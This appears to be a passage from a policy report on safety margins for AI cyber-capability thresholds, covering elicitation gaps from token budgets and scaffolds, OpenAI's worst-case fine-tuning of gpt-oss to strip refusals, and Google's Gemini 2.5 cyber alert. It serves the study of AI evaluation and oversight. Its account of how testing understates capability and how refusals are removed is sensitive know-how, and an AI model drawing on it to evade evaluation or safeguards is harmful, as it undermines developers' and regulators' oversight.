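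Repeating short attempts does not make up for a token budget that is too small. If a task needs 30 million tokens and each attempt stops at 2.5 million, all 75 of 75 attempts will fail. AISI found a task much like this, a simulated network attack called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. To judge a developer's result, outsiders therefore need to know how many tokens each attempt could use as well as how many attempts there were.

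Scaffolds should matter especially in long network attacks, because the model has to remember what it has found across many machines. Incalmo is one of the scaffolds researchers have built for such attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues list it among the more complex systems available to testers, and OpenAI researchers cite it as part of the evidence that a scaffold can improve results by keeping track of progress and handing parts of the job to helper agents. Neither group says how large the improvement is. The effect of scaffolds on long network attacks may be one of the largest parts of the elicitation gap, but it is less well measured than their effect on puzzles.

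### The worst case for an open-weight model

If a model proves more capable than its tests showed, a developer that offers it through its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. The developer can do neither once it has published the weights, because anyone can then retrain the model, remove its refusals and run it in scaffolds built later.

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to estimate how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They retrained the model on 264 hacking challenges using reinforcement learning, which has a model practise tasks and rewards what works. They held back the professional-level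 challenges for the final test.

The retrained model did slightly better on those challenges, but the gain was smaller than the margin of error. It still scored below o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its High threshold. Imitating a stronger model's solutions, choosing between several next steps and making more attempts each added at most four percentage points. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints.

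Wallace and colleagues think the gain was small because OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss thoroughly to work as an agent. The model did not refuse their cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. It failed mainly because of general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach, and more practice at hacking did little to fix these.

They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That is several times as many as Google DeepMind has allowed, but an attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many.

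OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in cyber even after this retraining. This is good evidence that hacking-specific training added little at the time, but weaker evidence of the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and included no real, previously unknown flaws, and that they used simple scaffolds although better ones existed. The zero scores on the simulated networks also don't show how close the model came to succeeding, because an agent can complete most of an attack and still score zero.

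If a model runs on the developer's servers, the margin has to cover newly invented techniques only until the developer reassesses or withdraws the model. The margin for an open-weight model has no such end date. OpenAI therefore gave more weight to whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already do with other models. That question is reasonable, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that several releases can each add little and together reach a dangerous level.

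### Does strong in-house testing close the gap?

Developers can fairly reply that the largest gains above came from weak starting points, such as a basic agent or a single attempt, and that no serious developer would test only that way. A company that uses its best scaffold, tries many times and fine-tunes the model should leave much less capability for others to find. The gpt-oss study supports this, as does the modest improvement that outsiders got from GPT-4 after OpenAI's own training.

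AISI's results are the strongest evidence against it. The institute specialises in this work and its testers were skilled, but its earlier limit of 2.5 million tokens understated what recent models could do. The limit had been sensible for older models and became too low when newer ones could make use of more time. A developer's elicitation can go out of date in the same way, even if it was excellent a year earlier.

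The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outsiders reportedly used scaffolds to reveal more cyber capability in some models than developers' pre-release tests had shown, but it doesn't give the size of the difference. The experiments above don't give it either, because none compares a developer's final cyber score with what outsiders later got from the same model on the same challenges. That comparison would settle much of the argument, and developers could make it possible by letting outsiders run the developers' private tests some months after release.

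For now, outsiders have to judge elicitation by the effort that developers describe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of 75% for showing that its elicitation would match attackers' elicitation. The developer had promised to scale its effort to attackers' resources, but the evaluation still raised the questions of what resources the developer assumed and how much computation it would use for fine-tuning.

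Cost is a weak reason to keep test budgets small. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. Making 75 attempts at each of 50 challenges would cost $37,500 at the average price and $225,000 at $60 a run. Harder tasks will cost more, but a company that trains frontier models can afford this.

### How large a gap a cyber margin would have to absorb

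| Source | Change in the test | Result | Would 10 to 100 attempts have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, ten attempts instead of one | 30% to 50% | Yes |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o, better agent and five attempts | 30% to 92% | Only in part |
| Wei and colleagues | Small open-weight model, $36 of computing | 58% to at least 81% | Probably much of it |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss, retrained on hacking challenges | Gain within the margin of error | Little to catch |
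| AISI | Frontier trend, 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | Time horizon of about 2 hours to 14 hours | Not where a task needs one long run |

The time horizons can be roughly converted into months of progress and compared with the first safety margins. Going from two hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings. AISI had found that frontier models' horizons doubled every 4.7 months with the small budget, so the larger budget was equivalent to about 13 months of progress. The single model that went from 40 minutes to four hours gained about 12 months. A 6x buffer covered six to nine months, so the difference between a small and a large token budget could have used up all of it.

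If effective compute grows 15x a year and cyber skill keeps pace, 12 to 13 months of progress equals a 15x to 20x increase in effective compute. The earlier worked example allowed only 2x for elicitation. That was reasonable for a developer whose tests already drew out nearly all of a model's capability, as OpenAI's appear to have done for gpt-oss. For a developer that tested at 2.5 million tokens while attackers used 50 million, 2x was too low by a factor of about eight to ten. Replacing 2x with 20x would raise the example's total margin from about 23x to about 230x.

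A margin of 230x is unworkable because it would set the warning level far below the capability of plainly harmless models. A sensible developer would first test with large budgets and good scaffolds, so that the score includes most of these gains, and use the margin to cover the rest. The evidence supports an elicitation allowance between 1x and 20x, and a developer can justify the lower end only if it shows that its scores had stopped rising by the time it stopped testing.

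The range is just as wide for an alert threshold set as a benchmark score. On a set of 50 challenges, the gain from OpenAI's other methods on gpt-oss, at most four points, would equal at most two challenges. AISI's 8% of tasks would equal four challenges, and the 42 points that Palisade gained beyond repeated attempts would equal 21. These numbers give only a sense of scale, because a point on a high-school puzzle set is worth much less than a point on professional challenges.

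Some gains don't fit on either scale. A language model without a scaffold cannot run commands, so no amount of extra training compute would match what its first scaffold adds. A rise from zero on a simulated network may reflect the gain of one missing skill or a dozen. The value of extra attempts depends on whether the target is offline or live. Removing a model's refusals can raise its score from zero to a high one without making it more capable, so that increase belongs with the tests of safeguards and not in the capability margin.

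## 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro crosses Google's cyber alert threshold

In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1, the first of its models to do so. Google published the model's test scores and described its response, but it did not publish the score that triggers the alert or the score it would expect of a model at the CCL.

### The framework in force

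Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini, issued version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 4 February 2025, about seven weeks before Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. Under this version, an alert threshold "flags when a CCL may be reached before the evaluations are run again".

How much protection that gives depends on the time between evaluations. Version 1.0 gave figures for this interval, but in version 2.0 the company said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. Outsiders could no longer work out even a minimum margin from the framework.

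Version 2.0 had two cyber CCLs. A model would reach Cyber Autonomy Level 1 if it could drastically reduce the cost of complete attacks on organisations with limited security, for example by automating them. It would reach Cyber Uplift Level 1 if it could "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and so reduce their overall cost or resources by "an order of magnitude or more". Such attacks include stealing sensitive information from well-defended organisations and causing large-scale disruption to critical national infrastructure. Google DeepMind measured the reduction against what attackers could do with the AI tools of 2024.

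For a model to meet this definition, an attack that cost $1 million with 2024 tools would have to cost $100,000 or less with the model's help. The stated factor and fixed baseline make this level easier to check than most. The fixed baseline also means that gains across successive models are counted together. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, several small gains could add up to a dangerous one without any of them meeting the definition. Google has since rewritten the definition.

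### Why Google expected no sudden leap

An alert threshold is useful only if capability doesn't leap from below it to the CCL in one step. Google cited a paper by its own researchers, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), for the argument that such leaps are unlikely. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computation, data and research effort.

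Shah and colleagues do not assume that capabilities grow smoothly over time. If AI systems start to do much of the research, research effort could grow so quickly that capability rises sharply within weeks, even while keeping its usual relation to the inputs. This complicates the use of an alert threshold, which warns about what may happen before the next test. Continuity between inputs and capability supports such a warning only if the developer tests after a known increase in inputs, as version 1.0 of the framework intended, or knows how fast inputs will grow before the next test.

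Some of the evidence for continuity comes from other technologies. Researchers found several historical leaps that each equalled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, but only after an extensive search, and they concluded that a leap in AI was fairly unlikely. Shah and colleagues also explain why leaps should be rare in a field with thousands of researchers. The work splits into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one either leaves the others as bottlenecks or adds little to overall progress.

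Results on broad sets of AI tests have also been fairly smooth. One study cited in the paper predicted overall scores to within 20 percentage points for models with ten times the training compute. Another predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of that model's compute.

Performance on single tasks is less predictable. On some, models make little progress for a long time and then improve abruptly. But most of these jumps were no larger than 50 percentage points, and Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which a model went from chance accuracy to over 90%. In their two examples, GPT-3 on a set of maths word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models, training compute had also increased by roughly ten times or more.

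Some jumps also come from how a test is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and the test gives no partial credit. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the task 11% of the time, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it 60% of the time. A gradual improvement in skill therefore produces a jump in the score. Shah and colleagues accept that this is only limited reassurance, because in practice it often matters whether the whole task succeeds. Capture-the-flag challenges and real break-ins are both all-or-nothing in this way.

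Shah and colleagues also consider what could break the assumption. A new AI paradigm would force a complete rethink. A radically different training method might produce a leap, though they consider that unlikely. A certain level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at once. Outsiders might also discover a technique that greatly improves models already on sale. Shah and colleagues call this "potentially destabilizing" because many users would suddenly have capabilities that nobody had tested for safety.

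They think developers can cope with surprises that are not too large, too frequent or too general. Less predictable progress requires a wider safety margin, and beyond some point adequate protection becomes impractical.

This argument is good for general capability but weaker for a cyber threshold. Hacking is a fairly narrow skill, and according to the paper's own evidence, narrow skills improve less predictably. An alert threshold also has to guard against much smaller leaps than one from guessing to 90%. If a model already solves half of the hard challenges in a set, a jump of 50 percentage points means it solves them all.

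### The benchmark behind the alert

The alert came from version 1 of the key skills benchmark, which Rodriguez and colleagues had introduced in March 2025, the month of the model's release. It tests four skills:

- reconnaissance, which is finding information and using it in an attack
- tool development, which is writing software for hacking
- tool usage, which is working with common and specialised tools
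- operational security, which is staying hidden during and after an attack

Google used 48 challenges and rated eight as easy (college student level), 28 as medium (graduate student level) and 12 as hard (experienced cybersecurity professional level). Rodriguez and colleagues had started with 50, and the missing two are probably the "strawman" challenges, which only test whether a model can follow basic instructions.

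The first model tested, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, was much better at some skills than others. It succeeded 40% of the time at operational security and 30% at developing malware, but only 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. Gemini 2.5 Pro, unlike 2.0 Flash, reasons at length before acting, which should reduce these mistakes.

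For the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google used what it called a "simple harness". The model could run commands and Python scripts, and a prompt told it to think about its plan and adjust it. Google made 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and, as usual, counted a single success as a solution. (The 100 attempts listed for this model in the Gemini 3 Pro report presumably come from a later test.)

Google gave the 2.0 models only 10 to 30 attempts, which makes the improvement between generations look larger than it was. But the simple harness probably lowered the new model's scores, judging by Palisade's results with better agents.

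Google also ran an older suite of 102 challenges: 76 easy ones from InterCode-CTF, 13 medium ones of its own and 13 hard ones from the training site Hack the Box. It used this suite only to assess Cyber Autonomy Level 1. A model that does badly on it cannot automate whole attacks, but might still save human attackers a lot of work on stages that the suite leaves out.

### The scores

Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from June, is the main account of the results. By then the model had solved 7 of 8 easy challenges, 14 of 28 medium and 6 of 12 hard. Google described its performance on the hard ones as surprisingly strong. Google had already reported in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that the version released in March reached the alert threshold with a lower score.

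| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total of 48 | Older suite (easy, medium, hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, experimental | 4/8 | 4/28 | 1/12 | 9 | Not given here |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, version 03-25 | 6/8 | 11/28 | 4/12 | 21 | 75/76, 10/13, 1/13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, version 05-06 | 5/8 | 13/28 | 4/12 | 22 | Not repeated |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to version 06-05 | 7/8 | 14/28 | 6/12 | 27 | 74/76, 11/13, 1/13 |
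| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August | 6/8 | 17/28 | 4/12 | 27 | 73/76, 13/13, 3/13 |

On the older suite, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved nearly all the easy and medium challenges but only one of the hard ones. Google concluded that the suite gave little information about how the model compared with earlier generations. Without the new benchmark, the company would probably have missed the rise that triggered the alert.

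The new benchmark had barely been tested, though. Google had only one earlier generation of models to compare with, so it had little basis for estimating how fast scores would rise or how far a given score was from the CCL. Scores also fluctuated, with the May version solving one fewer easy challenge than the March version despite doing slightly better overall. With only 12 hard challenges, one lucky or unlucky result changes the hard score by about eight percentage points.

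### Google's conclusion and response

Google wrote that it sets alert thresholds "significantly below the actual CCLs". It now thought a revised model might reach Cyber Uplift Level 1 "in the next few months". It decided to test cyber capability more often and speed up work on safeguards.

Google's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro was still below the CCL rested mainly on the hard challenges, which it considered most like real attacks. In May it wrote that the model struggled with "most" of them, and in June with "many". Both descriptions were accurate, since the number unsolved had fallen from eight to six. But Google did not explain why failing half of the hard challenges meant the model could not cut the cost of an attack by a factor of ten. A human attacker working with a model needs help only with the most expensive stages, and the model might provide that help even if it fails many challenges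 on its own.

Google also became less certain about how much protection the alert threshold gave. In the May card, Google wrote that it could "assume" that if a model stayed below the threshold, models developed before the next regular tests would not reach the CCL. In the June report, Google wrote that those models were "unlikely" to reach it. The later wording is better, because a margin can make an unnoticed crossing less likely but cannot rule one out.

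The company did test more often. It repeated some of the cyber tests on the early May version, published new scores for the early June version, and found that no version up to mid-June had reached the CCL. It disclosed less about its safeguards. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August, says the company had "deployed mitigations" for cyber, but not what they were or how well they worked.

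That was about four months after the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At the growth rate of 15x a year used earlier, effective compute increases about 2.5 times in four months, so the wait for safeguards alone could have used up a substantial part of a 6x margin. Google did not say when it switched the safeguards on, so the delay may have been shorter. Google had also done part of the work in advance. Version 2.0 recommended only the second of RAND's security levels for a model at the cyber CCL, and Google reported in August that the security of its models already matched that level. The remaining work was mainly to prevent and detect misuse by customers.

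### When the public found out

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. On 9 April, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the omission appeared to break several promises. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on all major new models more powerful than the existing best, and to include the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. It made similar commitments under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

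A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The spokesperson did not answer when asked whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said that companies unable to keep such basic promises were clearly releasing models too quickly.

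The first public statement of the crossing therefore came between 9 April, when there was still no card, and 9 May, the date of the updated card. It was probably not new on 9 May and may have been in an earlier edition, because Google marked the passages it had added about the May version, and the main finding about the cyber threshold was not one of them. The public learned of the alert between two and about six weeks after the release.

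Google can fairly argue that the March version was experimental, and its practice was to publish a full technical report once a model family became generally available. But people were already using the model. If a more dangerous model may arrive within a few months, a six-week delay could take up as much as half of the warning time for outsiders who need to prepare, such as the operators of vulnerable systems.

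### Deep Think and a second alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, belongs to the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro but explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google ran its full set of tests because the model was exceptionally different from the versions it had tested before. Deep Think was still above the cyber alert threshold, but Google judged it below the CCL. It solved three more medium challenges than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in June, but one fewer easy challenge and two fewer hard ones.

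Google had changed a few of the hard challenges to make them more realistic, which also made them harder, so Deep Think's lower score doesn't mean it was worse at hacking. The older models' scores also fell on the revised set, and Google reported that Deep Think did slightly better on it than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In provisional results, outside testers found Deep Think's cyber capabilities similar to those of earlier models.

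In June, Google had found Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and judged that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the CCL. Less than two months later, it reported that Deep Think had reached the alert threshold and that it could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL. Because both findings came at the same time, the margin gave no advance warning.

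To Google's credit, it tested Deep Think outside the regular schedule, as its framework intended for unusually capable models, and had safeguards and a safety case ready at launch. The finding also came partly from better assessment, since eight internal and seven external experts had studied specific scenarios in depth. The model may therefore have progressed less since June than its change in status suggests. But a margin has to cover mistakes in the earlier tests as well as progress since then. The case shows that a threshold "significantly below" a CCL could fail to give separate warning, though it doesn't prove that the cyber margin was equally thin, because the weapons assessment relied much more on expert judgment.

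### The missing number

The strongest criticism of Google's handling of the alert is that outsiders could not check the margin. They could estimate from what Google published how fast scores were rising, but not where the margin began or ended.

The published scores suggest a range for the alert threshold. The March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first Gemini model to reach it, solving 21 of 48 challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash had solved nine. If the threshold is a total score, it was therefore probably between 10 and 21. If it counts only hard challenges, it was probably between two and four. It could also combine scores with expert judgment.

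The published results do not show where the CCL lies on the benchmark. Rodriguez and colleagues had planned to turn test results into a "cost differential score", an estimate of how much cheaper a model could make an attack. The score would have connected the benchmark directly to a CCL defined by cost. But for Gemini 2.5, Google published only the number of challenges solved.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's total rose from 21 to 27 challenges solved between versions dated 72 days apart, or about one more challenge every 12 days. Suppose the trigger was 21. If a model at the CCL would solve 30 challenges, the margin was nine challenges, or about three and a half months of progress at that rate. If it would solve 40, the margin was 19 challenges, or about seven and a half months. The shorter margin would barely cover a quarterly test and a few weeks of work on safeguards, while the longer one would be reasonably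 comfortable. The rate is a rough guess from two noisy scores, but the published results are compatible with either margin.

The missing number matters more because Google changed the benchmark. Google said it had made some challenges harder, which means a model needs more skill to get the same score. If the trigger stays the same, the alert comes later and the margin shrinks. Google did not say whether it had lowered the trigger to match.

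In its accounts of the cyber tests, Google gave no reason for withholding the trigger. One possible reason is that the CCL doesn't correspond to any single score. According to the Deep Think card, cybersecurity experts review both the scores and records of individual attempts before deciding whether a model has reached the CCL. This is a sensible way to decide, and a precise CCL score might suggest more accuracy than the tests have. But the experts could publish a range, along with the kind of results that would change their minds.

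Keeping the trigger score secret might also stop a development team from tuning a model to finish just below it. Google already keeps the prompts for some of its safety tests from its developers so that they cannot train a model to pass. But developers would learn much less from a trigger score than from the challenges themselves, and Google could release the score after the model had crossed it. Google withheld details of its weapons scenarios to prevent misuse, but attackers couldn't learn how to hack from the score that triggers an alert on a private set of hacking challenges.

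Google was more open about its alert threshold for AI research. In the June report, Google said this threshold was an average score across a public set of research tasks, and that it was set above human experts' score because such short tasks are especially easy for AI. Outsiders still didn't have the exact figure, but they knew what it measured and roughly how high it was, so they could argue about whether it was too high.

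## 2025 to 2026: rules and recommendations that ask for a stated margin

Google's framework did not require the company to publish the missing score. On 10 July 2025, a few weeks after the June report on Gemini 2.5, the European Commission published its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), under which a developer that accepts the risk from a model has to include a safety margin in that decision and explain it to a regulator in writing. Researchers at Berkeley and METR made their own proposals, some with numbers, but no one has yet set out a full method for deciding how wide a cyber margin should be.

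### What the EU Code requires

The Code is voluntary. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help industry comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign the Code can use it to show that they are meeting their legal duties, though following it is not conclusive proof. The Safety and Security chapter covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro as an example of a covered model.

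Every signatory must assess whether its models could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. It must define measurable tiers of capability for that risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. These tiers do the same job as capability thresholds. When the signatory decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must apply a safety margin that is "appropriate" and takes account of uncertainty about:

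- the sources of risk, for example because the model may become more capable after the assessment
- the assessment, for example because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate
- the safeguards, for example because attackers may get around them

This covers growth, elicitation and test error, three terms of the sizing rule set out earlier. The list omits time to prepare safeguards, which the Code deals with elsewhere. A signatory that can foresee the risk soon becoming unacceptable must act before going any further with the model. It must also estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier its existing models have reached.

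The sizing rule measures only how far a model is from a threshold, and doesn't account for safeguards failing. The Code applies its margin to risk, so if a developer judges a highly capable model acceptable because of its safeguards, the margin has to allow for the chance that they fail.

Asking about past accuracy is a good idea because it ties the margin to a record others can check. A developer that had misjudged a threshold, as Google did shortly before Deep Think, would have to explain why its next margin should not be wider.

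The Code does not give a size, unit or formula for the margin. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, which does little to narrow the choice. On a set of 48 challenges, a signatory could propose a margin of two challenges or twenty. The Code does not require a separate alert threshold either, so a signatory could apply the whole margin when deciding whether a finished model has reached a tier, and meet the requirement without any early warning.

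### When a developer must test again

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which may be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify. They can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, or the tools and computation available to the model when it runs. The Code sets no minimum frequency for these tests.

A signatory must do a full assessment before putting a model on the market, and another if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk no longer holds. Such grounds include further training, new tools, a larger computing budget per task, serious incidents and better testing methods. This clearly improves on the compute triggers of 2023, which could miss gains that needed little extra training. AISI's finding that models did much better with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million would plausibly count as grounds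 for reassessing a model tested at the smaller budget.

A signatory must also update its report at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip the update if, for instance, the model has not changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month. Based on Anthropic's estimate of post-training gains, a model's effective compute could grow to about 1.7x between updates. The margin needs to cover at least that much growth, unless another trigger leads to an earlier update.

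The Code also reduces the elicitation gap by requiring testers to at least match the elicitation abilities of the attackers in the developer's own risk scenarios, including by adapting scaffolds, tools and computing budgets. A developer that assumes weak attackers can still meet this standard with weak tests, so its choice of scenarios affects how wide the margin needs to be.

### Who sees the margin

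For each model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office, which oversees these rules, a report with "details of the safety margins incorporated". The developer must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting the risk would fail. It may sometimes deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, but must send the part about margins without delay.

The public may see much less, because developers publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and can remove sensitive commercial information. A developer could therefore give the regulator the kind of number that Google withheld in 2025 without publishing it. This is a reasonable compromise if the regulator has enough experts to challenge the number. The experts who led the drafting doubted that it had enough, and supported a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100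 staff.

### What researchers and industry proposed

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Berkeley, comes closest to giving a numerical margin. It recommends setting thresholds well below the level of human experts, for example halfway to that level. The margin matters most for models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

"Halfway" is easy to remember but hard to apply, because it depends on how many of Google's 12 hard challenges an experienced professional would solve. If the professional would solve all 12, the halfway point is six, the number Gemini 2.5 Pro solved in June 2025. Under that reading, Google should have treated the model as having reached a formal threshold, but it reported only an alert. If the professional would solve nine, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already past the halfway point.

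The Berkeley recommendations also say that a developer should test a larger sample if the confidence interval around a result overlaps the threshold. If a model solves six of 12 challenges, and the 12 are a random sample of hard challenges, the 95% interval runs from roughly 25% to 75%, or three to nine challenges. A developer with a threshold at eight could not safely claim to be below it. This method is sound, but it covers only the part of the margin that comes from sampling error. Testing more challenges would not reveal how much a better scaffold could add.

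METR's template policy gives a method for setting warning thresholds but leaves most of the numbers blank. Besides the early warning thresholds described above, it has "pre-hazard thresholds" for developers behind the frontier. These are low scores on cheap public benchmarks, set significantly below the scores of both human experts and the leading models of early 2024. A model that reaches any of these scores must go through the more intensive tests. For cyber, METR suggests a benchmark called eyeballvul, on which the better of its two reference models scored 14.1%, but leaves the threshold blank. A footnote refers to a discussion of the safety margin, but the template doesn't contain one.

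METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a developer might put the EU Code into practice, but METR does not present it as a recommendation. A model reaches the lower cyber tier if it has a 50% success rate on challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A version from November 2025 adds a tier at 40 hours. The developer runs light tests each time effective compute doubles and at other triggers. The framework's paragraph on margins only restates the Code's three kinds of uncertainty.

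The November version also draws on California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI. The passage METR quotes covers how large developers define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk but doesn't mention a margin.

METR's eight-hour tier would still make a margin easy to state. AISI found that the time horizons of frontier models doubled every 4.7 months in its tests with a small token budget. That figure is for an 80% success rate. If horizons at a 50% success rate grow equally fast, they would grow 3.8x in the nine months that the earlier example allowed for the next test and the work on safeguards. The alert would then have to come at about two hours. If attackers could also get seven times the horizon that the developer had measured, as on AISI's trend line, the alert would have to come at about 18 minutes. Outsiders could dispute each of these assumptions, which they could not do with a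 promise that the margin is "appropriate".

The industry's own guidance is the least specific about margins. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that developers judge cyber thresholds on the combined evidence of several tests, because a single result is unlikely to settle the matter. It listed abilities that would be strong signs of a crossing:

- planning attacks
- discovering unknown flaws
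- writing complex malware
- gaining greater access inside a network
- attacking a well-defended target without human help

The Frontier Model Forum also suggested using training compute as a first filter and then comparing the new model with a reference model. These steps help a developer decide which models to examine closely, but not how early to issue an alert. The Forum acknowledged that no one yet knows which combination of evidence is enough, and that companies do not share a definition of "significant" help to an attacker. Its report therefore gives a principle for weighing evidence, but does not give a size for the margin or a way to calculate one.

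### Fixed margins or expert judgment

A fixed margin's main advantage is that people can check it. AIGI (2025), an AI governance research group at Oxford, makes a similar case for fixed risk tiers, arguing that they set definite points at which stronger precautions begin and that defining "unacceptable" forces people to decide how much risk they will take. If a developer announced an alert at 21 challenges and a CCL at 35, outsiders would know when a model had crossed a threshold and would notice if the developer moved it.

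But a fixed number may be little more than a guess, and it can go out of date, as the compute multiples of 2023 did. METR also warns that benchmark scores don't clearly show how able a model is to do real harm.

A margin that is too wide could also hurt defenders, who find and repair flaws with the same skill that attackers use to find them. If the margin leads a developer to restrict cyber work to vetted users, small organisations may lose access because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, they lack the staff or resources to pass the checks. Under METR's template, developers consider whether a model's potential for catastrophic harm is out of proportion to its benefits for cybersecurity.

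How much this matters depends on what the alert triggers. If it leads only to closer testing and a response plan, a wide margin takes up some of the developer's staff time and computation but does not affect defenders, who lose access only when the developer adds restrictions. Defenders' loss of access is therefore a good argument against restricting harmless models, but a weak one against an early alert.

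Experts can consider evidence that a score leaves out. An expert who reads test records may see that a model failed because a tool was broken, or that it solved a challenge by luck. Experts can also adjust their assessment when a new scaffold appears. But outsiders can't tell whether the experts applied the same standard to the next model, or whether a planned release influenced them. The EU Code partly addresses this by having the developer explain its judgment to the AI Office.

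A better arrangement would specify the calculation and leave the inputs to experts. The developer would publish its estimate for each term of the sizing rule, giving a range where it is unsure. Some of the estimates would be wrong, but critics could then say which ones, and results from later models would show who was right. The Code's requirement for "details" allows such a calculation but does not mandate it.

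### The EU requirement applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro

The comparison below shows what Google would have needed to publish for an outsider to judge the cyber margin by the Code's standard. It does not test whether Google complied, because Google's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 came out before the Code.

| What the Code asks about | What Google published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A measurable tier not yet reached | A CCL defined as a tenfold cut in the cost of attacks | The benchmark results expected at that level |
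| Capability gains after the assessment | A later model might reach the CCL within months | The width of the margin, the expected rate of progress and the date of the next test |
| Under-elicitation | A simple harness with 30 to 50 attempts per challenge | An estimate of what better software would add |
| Accuracy of similar assessments | Scores for earlier models | A comparison of earlier forecasts with later results |
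| Failure of safeguards | A decision to speed up work on them | Evidence of how well they would work |

The most useful additions would have been a range for the CCL score and the date of the next full test. Readers could have used both to estimate whether the test would come before a model reached the CCL.

The gap could also affect later models. Under the Code, a model released before July 2025 can serve as a "safe reference model" if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A newer model may then count as similarly safe if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and shows no other sign of greater risk. In that case, the developer need not give outside evaluators the usual free access to test it for that risk. Google could in principle use Gemini 2.5 Pro as a reference model for cyber, although it never published the margin behind its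 finding that the model was below the CCL. The Code also requires the comparison between the two models to include a "sufficiently wide safety margin", but does not specify its size.

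## September 2025 to April 2026: Google redefines its cyber level and adds a harder test

Between September 2025 and April 2026, Google adjusted the safety margin below its Cyber Uplift Level 1 while its newest models were inside that margin. In June 2025 it had thought that a revised Gemini model might reach the level within a few months. In September it redefined the level. In November it released Gemini 3 Pro, which solved nearly all the hard challenges on the existing cyber benchmark and none on a new, more realistic one. The following April it changed what an alert can lead to.

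### Three definitions of the cyber level

The four versions of the framework contain three different definitions.

| Version | What a model at a cyber CCL can do | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations, or enable an amateur to make sophisticated, severe attacks | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations, or cut the cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold | For the tenfold cut, the AI tools of 2024 |
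| 3.0, September 2025, and 3.1, April 2026 | Help enough with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |

Google also changed the type of attacker it focused on. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* focused on amateurs who could suddenly carry out attacks that had required expertise. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) focused on fairly well-resourced groups, which might attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more often if each attack cost less. The cyber definition in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) mentions neither a type of attacker nor an amount of cost savings.

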